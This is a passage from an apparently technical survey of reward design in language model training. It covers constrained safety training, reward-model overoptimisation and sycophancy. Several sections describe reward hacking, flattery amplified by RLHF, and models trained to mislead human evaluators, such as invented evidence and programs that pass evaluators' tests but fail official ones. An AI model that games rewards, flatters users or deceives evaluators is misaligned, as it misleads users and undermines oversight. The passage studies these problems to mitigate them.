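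The helpfulness judgements train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness judgements train a *cost model*, C, which also learns from a label that marks each reply as safe or unsafe. These labels supply the zero point that comparisons lack, so a positive cost predicts a harmful reply and a negative cost a harmless one. The aim is to

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ limit

To do this, the policy trains on (R − λC) / (1 + λ), and λ changes after each step according to

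log(new λ) = log λ + α × λ × (average C − limit)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. With λ at 1 and α at 0.04, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to 1.08, and a cost 2 points below it lowers λ to 0.92. Harm therefore gets more weight when the model is too harmful and less when it is comfortably within the limit.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. The share of harmful replies to their test prompts, many of which asked for something dangerous, fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer its replies about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. Not all of the improvement came from the constraint, because each round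 also brought new annotations, and the last two added prompts from researchers trying to provoke harmful replies.

A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. In GPT-4's evaluations, weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the changing multiplier did.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to be safe, but they limited the average cost instead because the stricter rule is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. The average can meet the limit even when some replies are seriously unsafe. For example, nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0. The researchers tightened the limit from 0 to −3 in the second and third rounds, which leaves a margin but still doesn't guarantee that every reply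 is safe.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the limit on average cost, and requires the model to meet that limit with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces Safe RLHF's changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when expected cost exceeds the limit. Another successor to Safe RLHF, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

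### Giving one reward priority

A designer can rank one reward above another and let the lesser one count in full only when the main one is high enough. Leng and colleagues studied a gate of this kind in 2026. Each task has a primary reward, such as the correctness of a maths answer or the share of a writing task's criteria that a reply meets. Replies also earn an auxiliary reward for brevity, and replies to writing tasks earn another from a learned reward model. If the primary score is below one half, an auxiliary score can't exceed the primary score. Otherwise the auxiliary score counts in full.

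The gate protects the primary reward only when a reply fails, so among replies that pass, a short one can still earn more reward than a better one. Dropping the auxiliary rewards altogether raised a 4-billion-parameter model's maths score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3.

CONCUR changes the auxiliary scores as little as possible while ensuring that no reply with a higher primary score gets a lower auxiliary score. Suppose two replies have primary scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and standardised auxiliary scores of −1 and 1. CONCUR replaces both auxiliary scores with their average, 0, so the first reply gets the higher combined reward. Replies with a perfect primary score also receive equal auxiliary scores, which prevents tiny differences in length from driving training once every solution is correct.

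Leng and colleagues compared CONCUR with seven other methods on 15 tests. One of these, *SAW* (2026), adjusts the weights during training. The table gives average scores for three language models:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (GDPO) | 54.3 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| Changing weights (SAW) | 54.2 | 58.0 | 54.5 |
| CONCUR | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |

Halving the auxiliary weights helped less than CONCUR did. This makes sense for maths, because when all the solutions are correct, only the auxiliary reward distinguishes between them, even if its weight is small.

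The results provide less evidence about learned human rewards, since four of the five auxiliary rewards measured length. The fifth was learned but applied only to writing, where the same language model provided both the primary reward and the main test scores. When a different model judged the writing, the gains over fixed weights were smaller, and on OLMo five of the seven other methods did better than CONCUR. None of the seven used a constraint like Safe RLHF's, so the comparison does not show whether gates or limits work better. Leng and colleagues note that strict priority is wrong if a designer would accept a tiny loss in the primary reward for a large gain in another.

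### Combining objectives inside the reward model

Designers can also combine objectives earlier, while training the reward model. A model trained on ratings of separate qualities should be harder to exploit than one trained only on overall preference, because a reply has to do well on several measures at once. But detailed ratings are scarce, so such models are often less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether averaging the two kinds of model combines their strengths. They used prompts unlike those in the training data and had a larger reward model judge the results. In reinforcement learning, the average of two separately trained models worked better than earlier methods. But in best-of-n sampling, it did worse than the preference model alone because the weaker model's errors worsened the combined score.

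Their single network with two outputs, one for comparisons and one for ratings, beat the others in both settings. Using only its preference output worked about as well as averaging both outputs, so most of the benefit seems to come from what the shared network learns rather than from combining the scores afterwards. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a proof that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating, assuming that preferences and ratings are positively related. The guarantee covers only the average, so a reply could still do badly on one quality.

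### Who sets the weights and limits

Weighted sums of rewards remain common. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that Kimi k1.5, a Chinese language model from 2025, combined automatically checkable rewards, a learned reward model and a reward for length. A weighted sum is simple to implement, but it lets a large enough gain on one objective offset any loss on another, so it suits style and length better than safety. The weights also need tuning by hand, and the best values depend on how long training lasts.

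Dai and colleagues argue that a preset limit is easier to carry over to new applications than tuned weights. A limit can also be easier for outsiders to debate if it is expressed as something people can count. For example, a regulator or customer could ask for fewer than 1 per cent harmful replies and have people check the result. A limit of −3 on a cost model's output is as hard to interpret as a weight of 0.3 on a safety score, because both are meaningless without the scale. A limit also gives the agent no reason to improve further once the agent has met it.

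Designers must also choose which objective to maximise and which to constrain. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness and limits harm, whereas *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises safety and requires a minimum level of helpfulness. In its experiment, the policy chose between two answers to each prompt and had to keep average helpfulness at about −0.65 or higher. By the learned scores, average safety rose from −1.90 under the original policy to −1.60, and average helpfulness rose from −0.89 to the required level.

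*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines preference weights for "soft" objectives with fixed thresholds for "hard" ones. With this approach, a company could let users decide how concise or friendly a chatbot should be without letting them lower its safety threshold.

### Adding an objective to a balanced mixture

Adding a reward can change the trade-off between existing objectives even if their weights stay the same. Suppose training on the three painkiller answers maximises helpfulness + 0.6 × safety. Answer B scores highest with 1.18, ahead of A with 1.14. The designer then adds approval with a weight of 1. Answer A now scores highest with 1.94, and the safety score of the top answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

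A gate that excludes answers with a safety score below 0.5 would rule out A, but C would then win, and helpfulness would fall from 0.7 to 0.4. A constraint also protects safety but not helpfulness. With the limit of 0.6 on average safety, adding approval to the objective raises λ from 0.5 to 0.8 and changes the best policy from equal shares of A and B to 60 per cent A and 40 per cent C. Average safety stays at 0.6, but average helpfulness drops from 0.8 to 0.7. A designer who wants to preserve helpfulness as well has to set a separate limit on it.

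The effect of a new reward also depends on its correlation with the existing ones, but a positive correlation at the start of training does not guarantee that raising one reward will raise the other. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts tended to rise with helpfulness and fall with safety, so rewarding hearts could be expected to favour helpfulness and work against safety. When Meta trained on hearts, however, helpfulness scores fell. Han and colleagues attribute this to more optimisation for hearts leaving less for the other goals.

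## When the agent exploits errors in the reward model

Every reward model overrates some replies and underrates others. These errors may largely cancel out over a random sample of replies, but a policy trained on the scores produces more of whatever scores well. That includes replies the reward model overrates, such as the needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot.

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four replies, and each score is the reply's true quality plus an error:

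| Reply | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The errors average zero. A designer now draws one or more different replies at random and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Replies drawn | Average score of the reply kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
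| 4 | 5 | 2 |

Drawing two replies and keeping the one the reward model scores higher improves quality because it usually removes the worst replies. Drawing more replies makes it more likely that the candidates include one the model overrates, which is then chosen over a better one. As more replies are drawn, the score keeps rising while quality falls back to that of a single reply. Training past the point where a higher score brings better results is called overoptimisation.

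*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several possible causes, including noise in the reward model's scores. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high score raises both in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, a reply that scores 4 points above average is typically only 2 points above average in quality. Quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality.

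The fall probably comes from replies unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps.

### The curves of 2022

Measuring true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

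They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off, and both have to be fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the first curve gives:

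| Replies sampled (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at d = α/2β = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. It is quite flat, so a designer who stops at 100 samples still gets 94 per cent of the largest possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

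The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at a distance d of about 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised.

Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

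The widely used KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A gold model also can't reveal every problem. The proxies were built on the same family of language models as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its errors. Because the gold model's labels are treated as the truth, the comparison also can't detect mistakes that human raters have in common.

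### How much the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain in true reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model, and K, which equals d², is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy.

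The rule combines two limits, both proved for a simplified model where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. First, a policy that moves by K can't gain more than σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons provide information about at most 2M replies, so if a share p of replies suits any given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), roughly the expected gain from picking the best of 2pM random replies.

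With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1 per cent, the second limit is 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7. The first limit reaches 4.2 when K is 8.7, so moving the policy further than that can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons would justify sampling about ten times as many replies.

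To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score each could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. A linear function of √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks. When they added noise that reversed a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 per cent.

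The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is strong, since a straight line in M explained only 57 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. The square root is less certain, because plain log M fit about as well for that proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels.

In both the new rule and the 2022 curves, the gain from best-of-n sampling starts out roughly proportional to d. After that, the 2022 curves follow one proxy past its peak and into decline, while the new rule gives the height of the peak and how it depends on the data. Under the new rule, a policy that made ideal use of its data would level off instead of getting worse.

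Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies that a fixed policy had already written, so they did not test the rule on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so some of the benefit may have come from covering more topics. Extra comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

### Why low error on the training data is not enough

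Suppose a reward model scores every reply correctly except one, which it overrates by 10 points. If the starting policy gives that reply once in 10,000 times, the model's average error is 0.001, and an ordinary test would probably miss the problem. But if training leads the policy to give that reply every time, the average error becomes 10.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a general bound that combines the reward model's error on its training data with a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that data. This coefficient can magnify even a small error.

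A KL penalty may not prevent the agent from exploiting errors in the reward model. If the policy always gives a reply that originally had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the KL divergence is 9.2 nats. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 points, but the policy gains 10 points of reward.

Ackermann and colleagues showed that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's replies may not solve the problem, because a reward model of limited capacity can't match people's preferences everywhere. Training gives the model the best fit for the replies in its training data, but a different fit is generally best for the replies the policy writes later, much as a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve misses the rest.

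### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty can fail more completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one reply in a billion. If a policy produces such replies 1 per cent of the time, its average score rises by about 10 points or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.15.

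The policy can do the same with even rarer errors. If replies with errors above 100,000 make up 0.01 per cent of its output, the score again rises by at least about 10 points, but the KL divergence is just 0.002. True quality hardly changes because almost all the replies are the same as before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, so a stronger KL penalty doesn't rule it out. With normally distributed errors, by contrast, making errors above 1,000 occur 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty leads to ever higher quality.

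The two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. In one test, they searched automatically for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain only about 0.02 points, so exploiting these errors would not be worthwhile. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so more extreme errors may exist.

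Light tails don't make a reward model safe, since quality still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors are not independent of quality, and replies with large positive errors tend to be bad. A designer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by setting both a minimum and a maximum reward. But when extreme outcomes are real, as in stock trading, the agent would then ignore the difference between a loss that already earns the minimum and a far larger one.

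### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

One remedy is to fit several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose three models score one reply 9, 6 and 3, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first reply has the higher average, at 6. If the designer subtracts the standard deviation of each reply's scores from its average, the first reply loses 2.4 and drops to 3.6, below the second, which stays at 5.

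Checking several reward models against each other catches errors only if the models make different mistakes. Models fitted to the same preference comparisons can all learn to overrate long answers, and they will then all give a long, bad answer a high score.

Another pessimistic approach is to consider every possible set of true rewards within some distance of the reward model's scores. *Robust optimisation* usually chooses the policy whose worst-case reward is highest. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious. They instead minimise the worst-case *regret*, which is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy for that case.

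For example, suppose two replies score 3 and 2, and that the errors in these scores may add up to 2 points:

| Share of the first reply | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A policy that maximises its worst-case reward gives each reply half the time, regardless of which scored higher, while one that minimises its worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring reply 75 per cent of the time and the other reply the rest of the time as a hedge.

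In training, the method becomes a bonus for replies with high scores that the policy rarely gives. The assumed size of the errors grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods on a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. PPO and GRPO, in the first two rows, are standard reinforcement learning algorithms without any added protection:

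| Method | Highest gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Average of an ensemble | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO. Earlier studies cited by Aouad and colleagues found that ensembles and pessimistic scores can reduce overoptimisation, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

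The regret method did best, but its gold reward was still far below its proxy reward, and every method could get worse once the policy had moved too far. The results in the table also depend on the designer stopping at the best moment, which can't be identified without a gold standard. Wang and colleagues proved that minimising regret is at least as good as maximising worst-case reward when the reward model ranks all replies correctly. If the model ranks a bad reply highest, this guarantee no longer applies, and the policy may favour that reply because it relies on the ranking.

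### Refitting the reward model as the policy changes

A designer can also refit the reward model to suit the policy's current replies. Ackermann and colleagues do this without new labels, by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. The weight of a comparison is

[π(winner) × π(loser)] / [π₁(winner) × π₁(loser)]

where π is the probability of a reply under the current policy and π₁ its probability under the starting policy. If the current policy is twice as likely to write the winner and three times as likely to write the loser, the comparison counts six times. After refitting, training continues with the current policy as the new reference for the KL penalty.

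They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, and a gold model judged the results. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 63 per cent under ordinary training to 74 per cent with two refits. For chatbots, the gain was about 3 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate for summaries rose from 57 to 70 per cent.

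These gains may come mainly from changing the reference for the KL penalty rather than from the new weights. In one comparison, ordinary training won 59.6 per cent of the time. Changing only the reference raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 68.6 per cent with one refit and 71.7 per cent with two.

The weights also could not have much effect, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Reweighting can't add information about kinds of replies missing from the old data, and it requires knowing how likely the starting policy was to write each reply.

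Fresh labels do supply such information. Ziegler and colleagues' summariser had already shown their value with human judges, and Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much they might help. If training covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a newly fitted reward model in each, the gold score should rise by

β × d × log k

With α at 1, β at 0.4 and d at 4.5, one round gives a gain of 1.8, while two would give 3.0 and four would give 4.3. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that α and β stay the same in every round. The formula's slope also grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so it predicts unlimited gains from enough tiny rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

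Designers also have to decide which replies people should label. Labelling only the current policy's output may leave out the replies it will write next. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the shortfall from the best possible policy depends on the refitted reward model's error on the labelled replies and on how well those replies cover the policies between the best one and the one that training on the refitted model would produce. More labels reduce the error, but poor coverage can still make the shortfall very large. The paper's method therefore selects replies for labelling that cover the range of policies that training might need to reach.

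Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that alternately training the policy and refitting the reward model can lead both to converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

### Repairing a reward with feedback

Sometimes designers have a hand-written reward that is mostly right but has a few serious flaws. In a simulated traffic task, for instance, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles couldn't slow them down by merging. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and learn a correction to it:

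repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

where g starts at zero. In each round, they train a policy on the repaired reward and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. They then fit g to all the preferences collected so far.

Two extra terms in the loss keep the correction small. If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the first term holds g near zero for both behaviours. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the order can be fixed by raising the reward for the better behaviour or lowering it for the worse one. The second term favours lowering the worse one's reward, because reward hacking usually comes from rewarding bad behaviour too much. Without these terms, the repaired reward gave too much credit to the reference policy's mistakes, and the results were worse and less stable.

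The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and a small game about watering tomatoes. In every task, the method eventually matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a whole reward from preferences, and its final policy outperformed the reference policy. It also needed fewer preferences in every task except traffic control, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well early on. The method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

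The repaired rewards still had flaws, since longer training on them eventually worsened performance in the insulin task, although it maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved only that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Their proof assumes that people judge each decision by how far it fell short of the best one, and that they do so without error.

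All the preferences in these experiments came from a program that had access to the true reward and compared entire runs. A person would find it much harder to compare two runs of the insulin task, which have 5,760 steps each, and might not notice the few decisions that the correction needs to target.

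## When people's judgements reward the wrong thing

Even a reward model that predicts people's preferences without error can reward the wrong thing, because people may prefer an answer that agrees with them, sounds confident or looks finished over a correct one. Researchers have studied this most closely in chatbot sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

### How training spreads agreement

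In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the conditions under which training on a learned reward, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a behaviour more common. They start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which weights each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward. Their β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient called β in earlier formulas, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure towards high reward.

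Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees 30 per cent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Agreeing has a reward of 1 and correcting has a reward of 0. With β at 1, the weights are 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for agreement and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for correction, so the chatbot now agrees 0.82 / 1.52, or 54 per cent, of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 76 per cent of the time.

For any behaviour, the change in how often it occurs is

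covariance of the behaviour with e^(βr) ÷ average of e^(βr)

with both quantities measured on the original policy's replies. The covariance is positive when replies that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than the others. Here it is 0.36 and the average weight is 1.52, which gives the rise of 24 percentage points. The behaviour doesn't have to be what raters liked. If flattering replies also happened to be better written, a reward for good writing would spread flattery too.

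The result also depends on the starting policy. If the chatbot initially agreed with the false belief only 1 per cent of the time, that rate would rise to just 2.7 per cent with β at 1.

Average rewards can be misleading when optimisation pressure is high. Suppose every correction earns 1, while agreeing replies earn 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreement then earns half as much as correction on average, and with β at 0.1 the share of replies that agree falls slightly, from 30 to 29 per cent. With β at 1 that share rises to 71 per cent, because the agreeing replies that earn 5 get a weight of 148. A designer who checked for sycophancy after light training could therefore see it fall, only for it to rise with further training.

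### From raters to the reward

Shapira and colleagues define rater bias on a prompt as the log-odds that people prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, a positive bias means that agreeing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones, so light training makes agreement more common.

This average can differ from a count of votes. Suppose raters compare a correction with each of ten agreeing replies. They prefer nine of the replies to the correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, 1 per cent of the time. Raters choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the correction gets a slightly higher reward than the average agreeing reply.

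Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the false belief in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is therefore strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. If they are right, heart and thumb ratings are especially risky rewards, because the rater is always the user.

### A penalty for agreeing

Their proposed remedy changes the reward to

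r − λ × [1 if the reply agrees with a false belief, otherwise 0]

For each prompt, λ is the logarithm of the ratio of the average weight of agreeing replies to that of correcting replies, divided by β. If the result is negative, λ is zero. In the first example, λ is 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing and keeps agreement at 30 per cent. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all policies that agree no more often than the original, the one this penalty produces is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

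The penalty only prevents an increase, so the original 30 per cent remains. It also requires a program that can detect when the user's belief is false and when a reply endorses it. A reply can endorse a belief by omission, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse beliefs this way.

The experiments tested the theory of how agreement spreads, but not the penalty. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or had the user challenge the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling with a chatbot's ordinary replies. As the theory predicts, agreement became more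 common as n grew on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the others.

The reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Whether a chatbot becomes more sycophantic overall depends on the mixture of prompts and the size of the gaps. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. Nobody has yet shown how much of the benefit of ordinary training would remain with the minimal penalty.

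### What preference data favour

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence of how annotators choose between replies, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset using 23 features, then used the features to predict which reply annotators had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful replies.

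Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train the chatbot Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but they scored lower 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when this training began, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

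Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. Their team at Meta had a language model grade how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. They compared three datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used, HH-RLHF:

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference | Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
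|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed equally. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims. Chatbot Arena's high figure in the last column fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, as its voters do. But the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters.

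Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches chatbots to flatter. However, even a weak preference can have a large effect under strong optimisation. If 55 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing reply, the score gap is only 0.2. But with a KL coefficient of 0.1 (β = 10 in Shapira and colleagues' notation), the ideal policy would agree 76 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent before training. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal policy, so 76 per cent is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

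### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

People also judge answers by how convincing they look. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and had people check the results. In the first task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

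The story task used two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and one to Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
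| Story, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. After training, the story model invented more believable evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests people wrote. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the official tests, but the evaluator could easily find its mistake.

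In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward models for the story task were not given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model was given such a short extract that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model and the full story, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

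They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but on the story task this happened under a reward that could not depend on the truth. The story result is therefore good evidence of what such a reward does, but not of how often ordinary training misleads people. The programming result is less affected, though the code cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense programs. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, so the choice of reward mattered.

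### Flattery raises reported trust

A reward based on reported trust has a similar weakness. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that took their side and half to one that criticised them.

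People who talked to the flattering version became about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more, rating it 0.43 points higher on scales from 0 to 7 for performance qualities such as "capable" and "dependable", and 0.45 points higher for moral qualities such as "truthful". They were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

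The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the critical version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have distrusted it for being unfair. That explanation works less well for another experiment, where people imagined themselves in disputes that an online community had already judged. The critical reply there followed the community's verdict, yet the difference in trust was about the same.

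Rewarding the chatbot for its trust ratings would therefore reward flattery. If each point of reported performance trust were worth one point of reward, the flattering version would gain 0.43 points, and it would still earn more reward overall if worse advice lost it fewer points than that. Ratings of "capable" and "dependable" rose without any evidence that the chatbot was either, so the reward would increase overtrust.

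Guo and colleagues' site-search robot avoided this problem. Its bonus depended on whether its advice matched what the person found, so it could not earn the bonus through flattery. The problem arises when a designer rewards ratings instead of outcomes. Designers are most tempted to do this when outcomes are hard to observe, as with advice about relationships.

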